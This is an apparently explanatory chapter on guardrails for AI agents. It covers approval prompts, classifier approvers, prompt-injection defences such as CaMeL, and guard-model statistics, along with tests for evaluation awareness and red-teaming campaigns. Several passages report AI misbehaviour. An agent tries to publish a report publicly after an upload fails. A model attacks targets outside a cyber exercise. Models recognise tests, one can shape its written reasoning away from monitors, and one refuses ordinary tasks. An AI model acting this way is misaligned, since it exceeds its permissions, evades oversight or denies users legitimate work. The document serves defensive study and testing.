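People stop reading permission prompts when they see too many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so the company tested how 1,053 paid testers would respond to a dangerous one. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after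 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than usual, but records of real accidents also point to weak review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

Better prompts help, up to a point. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

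| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

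In the invoice case, the last prompt would show that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information added a gain small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the shortest prompt.

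Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better than asking them to approve each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan in advance. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

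### Using a model as the approver

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Software rules still decide simple cases. Reading files and editing the project need no review, because neither can do lasting damage. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier.

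The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions that the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of documents and web pages so that instructions hidden in them never reach the classifier directly. The classifier is a cascade of a fast check and a slower one that reasons before deciding.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full system of two checks wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full system also missed more real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It missed 17% of 52 such cases, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly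 treated the user as having agreed to it.

Auto mode still does much better than inattentive people. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and the comparison is with people who were clicking through prompts while doing other work. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

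### Permissions that grow and routes around a check

Users tend to grant more permissions over time because each one removes an annoyance. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost any program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

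*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust in the agent, so a product that widens permissions automatically could be acting on a preference users don't have. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the users' own rules while it runs. A deployer could also make permissions expire at the end of each task, though users would then see more prompts.

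A narrow permission is of little use if the agent can do the same thing another way. The remedy, which security engineers call complete mediation, is to check every route to a protected resource. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach a user's files through built-in file tools or typed commands, and separate controls govern the two. A sandbox that covers only commands is therefore not enough for unattended work, as Anthropic warns in its documentation.

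Agents find such gaps without malice, because looking for another way is part of how they solve problems. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Delegation can open another gap, because an agent treats work assigned by another agent as if a user had requested it. Anthropic's classifier therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over and the results when they come back. To test for such gaps, a team can list every route to a resource and try each one with the check switched on.

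### Separating instructions from data

Most defences against prompt injection rely on a model recognising hidden instructions. CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what such instructions could achieve even if no model recognises them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how its parts fit together:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted material.
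2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding the total on an invoice, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against policies written in code.

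In the invoice case, only the model without tools would read the vendor's note, so instructions hidden in it could not add a step to the program. A policy could also stop the agent from sending the auditor any file built from raw invoice rows.

The guarantee is called control-flow integrity. The program fixes every action the agent can take, and untrusted text can influence only which of the program's existing branches the agent follows. The text can still corrupt a value, such as a total, and the policies in step 4 can catch only some of the resulting damage.

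In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this guarantee does not hold when several CaMeL agents work together. Text from a web page can end up in the instructions one agent passes to another, and the second agent's planner then treats that text as trusted. Their replacement, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

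They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. Each model faced 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
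| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Across the five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5's completion rates exclude 52 ordinary tasks that the model refused, perhaps because they looked like part of a security test.

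Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step if it discovered halfway through that it needed one. Protection also seems to matter most on these open-ended tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to the defence, tested an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the most for the agent to decide and 13.9% when they left the least.

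For GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by about 21 points and stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. The attacks were fixed in advance, however, so this test may understate the defense's benefit. *AutoDojo* reports that on another strong model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from under 10% to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also lowered task completion by 35 points. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on which attacks the testers tried, but it does depend on the interpreter working correctly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current one fails to track some dependencies.

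Learned defences have also improved. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% with no extra safeguards, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the effect of auto mode. The effect of a reviewing model is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review.

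If an agent can move money or send out private files, and its work is predictable enough to plan in advance, a CaMeL-style design is probably worth using even though the agent will complete fewer tasks. An agent for open-ended research would lose too much of its usefulness under this design, so it needs tight permissions and isolation instead.

### When the check itself fails

A checking service can crash, respond too slowly or lack the information it needs. When that happens, a fail-closed system blocks the action, and a fail-open system lets it proceed unchecked. If the service works 99.9% of the time, a fail-closed agent would be idle for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a fail-open agent would run without the guardrail for the same amount of time.

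Products differ in what they do by default when a command can't be sandboxed. If the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code cannot start, the agent shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed a setting meant for organisations that require the sandbox. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, if a command can't run in isolation, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox, or an administrator can make it fail. Continuing without a sandbox is convenient for a programmer who is watching the screen, but the warning may go unread if the agent is unattended.

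Deployers also need to decide whether to block an action when information is missing. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In their tests, it blocked unknown cases as well as violations and reduced one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. A deployer that finds this too disruptive could let the agent keep reading during an outage and block only irreversible actions.

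Stop mechanisms also have to work when other parts of the system fail. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Each time a job asks for more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to refresh, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, and OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

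A fast agent can take many actions in thirty-five seconds, and stopping the model does not recall a payment it has already made or end a program it has already started. A useful drill therefore measures the time until the agent's last effect outside the system, and repeats the measurement with the checking service switched off.

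## Measuring error rates on fixed test sets

Testing a guardrail usually starts with a fixed test set, a list of cases with known correct answers. Testers run the guardrail on every case and count its mistakes. Because the cases stay the same, testers can compare two filters, or one filter before and after an update. The method suits guardrails that make yes-or-no decisions, such as the pharmacy chain's filter for attempts to get controlled medicines dishonestly.

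### From four counts to a threshold curve

A confusion matrix counts a guardrail's right and wrong decisions separately for disallowed and allowed cases. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained a guard model to detect toxic text, starting from a small language model called BERT. They tested it on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. With a threshold of 0.48, their results work out as follows:

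| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic prompts** | 86 | 14 |
| **Harmless prompts** | 6 | 94 |

Recall is the share of disallowed cases that the guardrail catches, here 86%. It equals 100% minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really were disallowed, here 86 out of 92, or 93%. The false positive rate is 6%. F1 combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

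This filter has an F1 of 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raised recall to 100%, but the filter then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect filter gives 1. The BERT filter's area was 0.956, and a filter built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.994.

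The area under the curve can be misleading because it includes thresholds that no product would use. A deployer mostly cares about false positive rates below 1%, and a test with 100 harmless prompts can't measure rates that low, since a single false positive already makes the rate 1%.

The perfect recall at 0.13 was also guaranteed, because Kezins and colleagues set that threshold to the lowest score that any of the 100 toxic prompts received. A fair test uses one set of cases to choose the threshold and another to measure the result.

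### When violations are rare

Half the prompts in that test were toxic, but in most products nearly all messages are allowed. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are disallowed, and its filter has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disallowed messages** | 95 | 5 |
| **Allowed messages** | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

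Only 95 of about 5,095 blocks are correct, so precision is about 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of allowed and disallowed messages, the same filter would have 99.5% precision. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a product unless violations are equally common in both. Recall and the false positive rate measured on a test set are better estimates, as long as the test cases resemble the real ones.

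Kezins and colleagues chose their 0.48 threshold by maximising recall minus the false positive rate, which gives a percentage point of each the same weight. But in the example above, one more point of recall catches one extra message, while one more point of false positives wrongly blocks about 10,000. The deployer has to decide how many wrong blocks it would accept to stop one more violation, based on the harm each would do.

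A precision of 2% may be fine if a flag only sends the message to a second filter, but it is far too low to justify closing accounts.

Rare violations also make recall hard to measure on live traffic. A random sample of 10,000 messages from this product would contain about one disallowed message. Teams therefore usually measure recall on attempts they have collected or written, and false positives on real traffic. The accuracy of the recall figure then depends on how well the team has anticipated what real attempts look like.

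### What a clean result proves

Suppose a filter catches all 300 disallowed cases in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A filter that misses more than 1% of the cases it should catch has less than a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test set. When a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence, so 30 trials give a bound of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

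The same reasoning applies when a test finds some failures. The pharmacy chain's pass mark for model errors was at most 6 contradictions in 3,000 answers, or 0.2%. An assistant that barely passes could plausibly have a true rate of nearly 0.4%, since one with that rate would still pass about 5% of the time. At 50,000 questions a week, this would mean about 200 contradictions instead of 100. If the chain needs to be confident that the rate is below 0.2%, it should set a stricter pass mark or ask more questions.

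Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If testers write ten requests and rephrase each one 30 times, they have 300 prompts but perhaps only a little more information than ten prompts would give. If ten independent trials produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 26%. The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so it does not cover an attacker who looks for weaknesses.

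### Filters that miss the same cases

Two filters that each miss 5% of disallowed cases would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent, but filters often fail on the same cases. The correct calculation is:

share missed by both = share missed by filter A × share of those that filter B also misses

If two filters each miss 5% of the inputs they should catch, but filter B misses 60% of what filter A misses, the combined miss rate is 5% × 60% = 3%. This is twelve times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

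Testers can measure the overlap by running filter B on the cases that filter A missed, but this takes a large test set. Even with 400 disallowed cases, filter A would miss only about 20. If filter B missed 12 of those, its true miss rate on such cases could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, and the combined miss rate from about 1.8% to 4%.

Testing only the complete system can hide the failure of a single layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model on biology requests that it should refuse. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time. But when SecureBio tested an early version with the separate biology classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Before that update, the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals,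 and a test of the complete system would not have shown this.

### Ten guard models on old and new prompts

Published scores for guard models usually come from public test sets, which may have influenced the models' training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

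The drop is partly due to the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that passes nearly everything would score much lower on the new prompts even if novelty made no difference. Recall is a fairer comparison because it uses only harmful prompts, and Young's totals are enough to estimate it. The last column gives a range because the published totals do not show how each model handled the ten harmless new prompts.

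| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

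The three strongest models caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both groups, so its 26-point drop in accuracy seems to come almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and benign prompts.

Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts may have been harder, since Young created them and chose styles likely to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one new prompt that a guard model was supposed to block is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which a company's security trainer might well ask. With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's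 drop but large enough to make the ranking on new prompts uncertain.

The models often missed the same prompts. If the ten models had missed harmful prompts independently, at their measured rates, about 140 prompts would have defeated seven or more of them. Young found 291, most of them harmful. Some overlap is expected because seven of the models belong to three families, but a deployer combining guard models cannot assume that models with different names have different weaknesses.

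Two of the models sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of labelling it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A filter's test should therefore count unusable outputs separately, and the deployer has to decide what the software does with them. The wording of a guard model's instructions can also affect its accuracy. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point.

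When two filters face the same prompts, testers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the prompts on which exactly one filter was right. McNemar's test, which Young used, calculates:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts that only filter A got right, and c is the number that only filter B got right. If b is 40 and c is 20, the result is 6.7. A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the filters were equally good. But ten models make 45 pairs, and about two would exceed 3.84 by chance, so Young required much stronger evidence for each pair.

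### GuardZoo and unfamiliar data

Mo and colleagues published a much larger comparison in May 2026, using GuardZoo, their relabelled set of 32,460 examples. Without further training, nine guard models correctly classified examples as safe or unsafe between 45% and 77% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. ShieldGemma scored 68% with 2 billion weights and 52% with 27 billion. Young had found the same pattern with the two smaller ShieldGemma models.

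Much of the improvement from further training disappeared on the two datasets that Mo and colleagues held out. The further-trained Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was still 81% there, down from 89%, but its F1 score for detecting unsafe content fell from 91 to 37.

Accuracy hid most of this failure because the held-out examples were mostly safe. The two scores imply that a filter that flagged nothing would have been right at least 76% of the time. Only about 5% of the model's decisions were correct flags, while about 19% were mistakes. LlamaGuard3-8B did better, with an F1 score of 66, even though the two models had been almost equal on familiar data.

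A deployer choosing between guard models would learn more from a few hundred examples of its own traffic, labelled under its own policy, than from a public ranking.

### Tests for over-refusal

Some benchmarks test for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. XSTest contains questions that use alarming words but are safe to answer, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench is a larger set with the same purpose. Both also include harmful requests, to expose filters that pass everything. In Young's tests, a community version of LlamaGuard passed 99.4% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones.

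A guardrail's score depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. Anthropic's production filter would refuse about 0.05% of live traffic, while PGuard flagged 14% to 16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Most of the harmless prompts in Young's test were ordinary conversations, yet Qwen3Guard-8B failed to pass 8.8% of them and LlamaGuard-3-1B 35.9%. Young treated all of these conversations as harmless, so a few of the failures may be labelling errors.

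To turn such a score into an estimate for a product, the deployer needs to know how common the difficult requests are. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and these make up 2% of a general chatbot's traffic, they add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. The pharmacy chain's customers often ask about overdoses and opioids. If half their questions are harmless but sound dangerous to the filter, the same 10% error rate would block 5% of all questions.

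Developers of large models increasingly report over-refusal alongside safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's capabilities and safety, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones. The card shows the over-refusal result as a chart, so deployers can compare the models but have no rate to plan with.

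### Leaked and selected test cases

Test leakage occurs when material from a test ends up in a model's training data. A guard model can then recognise a prompt it has seen before without having learned what makes the prompt harmful. Leakage is hard to rule out for public tests because developers train on very large collections of text, and often on public safety datasets. A similar problem arises when a team repeatedly adjusts a filter and checks it against the same cases, until the filter fits those cases better than it fits new ones.

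The usual remedy is to keep some test cases private or write new ones after training. OpenAI took a related approach when it tested Astra's resistance to known jailbreaks. Automated attackers generated the prompts, and half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. This is better than reusing the training attacker, but two attackers from the same company may still produce similar prompts.

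Comparisons between an old model and a new one also favor the new one if the testers choose cases that the old model failed. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI built some of its prompts to defeat earlier models, and it warns that low scores on those prompts are expected. Its benchmarks of difficult production conversations consist of cases that existing models handled badly, so error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

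Readers can account for such problems only if developers describe the test. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that Astra's system card gave barely any details of an internal test for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The card did not state the number of test items, so nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error. Reuel and Hardy also described a wider industry practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores.

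### Uneven performance across languages

An average miss rate can hide a language in which a guardrail works much less well. Suppose 90% of disallowed messages are in English and the filter misses 3% of them. The other 10% are in Tamil, and it misses 30% of those. The overall miss rate is 5.7%, which looks tolerable, but an attacker who knows about the gap can write in Tamil, and honest Tamil speakers get less protection from harmful answers.

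Young's results cover only English, so they don't show how the ten guard models handle other languages. Young cites a study of ten languages, which found that language models behaved more safely in widely used languages under ordinary questioning but were easier to attack in them. Testers therefore can't assume that a guardrail is always weakest in the least widely used language.

A guardrail trained on many languages still needs a separate test to confirm that it works in each one. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes balanced training examples in 46 languages, but showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take about 300 test cases per language with no misses, or 13,800 in total. Translating an English test set takes less work, but it leaves out the slang, spelling and mixed languages of real messages. The pharmacy chain assumed that its customers write in English, so its test result does not cover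 any who write in other languages.

### Errors by AI graders

Developers often use a language model to judge the thousands of answers in a large test. This grader also makes errors, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 3,000 answers, and 6 of them contradict a leaflet. An AI grader that catches 90% of the contradictions and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers will flag about 5 real contradictions and 30 good answers. With about 35 answers flagged, the assistant appears to miss its pass mark of 6 by a wide margin, although it actually met it.

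Checking the 35 flagged answers would let a pharmacist remove the false alarms but not find the contradiction the grader missed. The pharmacist should therefore also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

Checking only a filter's apparent failures for labelling errors biases the result, because corrections can only raise the score. Astroware reviewed HaloGuard's remaining misses and concluded that most were mislabelled test cases rather than real mistakes. This may be true, since public safety datasets contain many questionable labels. But the same datasets probably also contain mislabelled cases on which HaloGuard got credit for a wrong decision. Astroware was also reviewing a filter it promotes. A fairer review would include a sample of successes, without telling the reviewers which cases were successes and which were failures.

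OpenAI found a similar problem when it tested whether a monitor could tell from Astra's written reasoning that the model had acted without a required confirmation. The monitor often seemed to miss violations, but staff who read the records found that in most of these cases the monitor and the grader had disagreed for other reasons, for example about which file operation needed confirmation.

### Models that recognise a test

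Results from a fixed test apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, but capable models can often tell when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The GPT-6 Astra system card suggests treating results from tests the model recognises somewhat like results from leaked tests.

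OpenAI tried to make one test hard for models to recognise as a test by basing it on real work. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue from there. Another model simulated the responses of files and tools. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

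Even so, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement was real, but the exclusion covers only awareness that the models put into words.

Silent awareness is a growing concern because Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than Sol does. When told to change how it reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In its research on metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight instead of only the task), OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay readable as training continues.

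Outside testers found higher rates of awareness in more artificial settings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs of it in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out. The model often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

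The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, as one of its main findings, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

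A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly affects evidence about trained behaviour, such as refusals and agents' restraint. Software that rejects an unconfirmed order does so whether or not the model suspects a test.

### What a proof about a guard model covers

No test set covers every possible input. Formal verification tries to prove that a system behaves correctly for every input in a defined region. Nobody has a precise mathematical description of all harmful text, so Kezins and colleagues worked with a guard model's activations, the numbers it computes from each prompt. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

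Their method has three steps:

1. They ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through the guard model and recorded the activations just before the final layer.
2. They drew a box around these points, or several boxes around clusters of them. A box has a lowest and a highest value in each direction.
3. They calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. If it is above the threshold, the guard model flags every point in the box, including points that no tested prompt has produced.

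The last step is easy because a higher sum always gives a higher score, so only the lowest sum needs checking. It combines the lowest value of each number that has a positive weight with the highest value of each number that has a negative weight. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1. If the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which converts to a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the box passes. If the second number can reach 4, the lowest sum is −2 and the score is 0.12, so the box contains points that the guard model would wrongly let through.

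Kezins and colleagues tested guard models built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box failed at both thresholds they tried. Some of the 10,000 toxic prompts themselves scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, so a box drawn around all of them had to fail. An ordinary test would have revealed the same misses.

A box can also contain corners that no real prompt reaches. The researchers therefore also modeled the toxic activations with bell curves and calculated the share of the area under them that lay above the threshold. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised it to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT but produced many more false positives.

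The accuracy of these percentages depends on how well the curves fit the data. In the ordinary test, the Llama model caught all 100 toxic prompts at a threshold equal to the lowest score among them. About 1% of similar prompts should fall below such a threshold, not 20%. The difference probably arises because the curves for Llama do not account for relationships between activations, a simplification that Kezins and colleagues acknowledge.

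A passing box would guarantee that the guard model flags any prompt whose activations land in the box, but not that a new toxic prompt will land there. When the researchers drew a single box for Llama from 9,900 toxic prompts, only 23% of the toxic prompts they had set aside fell inside it. GPT-2's box contained 83%, but it also contained about 65 of 100 harmless prompts, which a guard model that passed the proof would also have to block.

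The counterexamples are also hard to use, because nobody can convert a point in the box back into a prompt for a developer to study. The proofs cover only toxicity and only the final layer. Extending them to the layers that turn text into activations remains an open problem.

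## Testing guardrails by red teaming

Unlike a fixed test set, red teamers respond to a refusal as a real attacker might, by rewording the request, looking up what has worked for other people, or trying again the next day. Their results are harder to interpret than a false negative rate because they depend on who was trying and for how long.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of getting past a guardrail, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

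1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guardrail would therefore probably fail against somebody who spends an afternoon on it. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If all the guardrail's failures in a test came from one unusual kind of request, an attacker who knows about it needs only one attempt, while others could try for weeks without success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

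Cisco tested 15 models against single requests and against attacks that continued over a conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 when the attacks were longer. For two models, it rose by more than 54 percentage points. But longer attacks succeeded less often than single requests against three Amazon models, so a persistent attacker's success rate can't be reliably calculated from single-request results.

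### Running a campaign

The pharmacy chain's misuse requirement already contains much of the plan for a campaign:

1. The chain fixes the scope and the threat model. Testers will attack the app as customers see it and try to get usable advice on deceiving a doctor or pharmacist. They play an adult without technical training.
2. It recruits 20 people who fit that description and decides what to tell them about the system.
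3. It sets a time budget of eight hours each.
4. It writes the scoring rules before anyone starts. Two pharmacists will judge whether an answer is usable.
5. When a tester succeeds, an engineer repeats the attack from a new account to find out whether it works again and which part of the system failed.
6. The chain rates the severity by how many different requests the attack works on, how useful the answers are, and how much skill it takes to repeat.
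7. Engineers repair the weakness, ideally for the whole family of similar attacks.
8. The testers try the old attack and new variations of it. The chain also reruns its legitimate questions, in case the repair blocks them.

The scope of a red-team test should specify the product's exact settings, because results can differ between settings. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on.

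Testers often get more access than an attacker would have. In September 2025, OpenAI described giving the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. UK AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and switch off individual safeguards. With this access, they could look for a weakness in the second layer without getting past the first. A test that finds no weaknesses is more convincing when testers have this much access, but an outsider would probably need longer to discover any weakness they do find.

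The time available for testing usually depends on the release date. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they find something worrying, the institute spends one or two weeks on further testing, including some expert red teaming. The most serious cases get several weeks. This approach saves expert time but depends on the automated tests detecting problems, and the institute considers it an open question how far they can replace the slower tests.

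Attacks are hard to score because a model can answer a question without giving useful help. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two successful attacks affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. If every answer counted as a success, both attacks would be rated as equally serious, and as bad as having no guardrails.

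Retesting is the step developers are most likely to skip when the schedule is tight. After UK AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also attacked the model with its latest automated tools. Both tests were necessary because a model can learn to resist attacks it has seen but remain vulnerable to similar ones.

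### Who does the testing

| Testers | What they do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | They know the design and can test every prototype | They may share the builders' assumptions |
| Outside firms | They bring experience from other companies' systems | The developer pays them and usually sets the scope |
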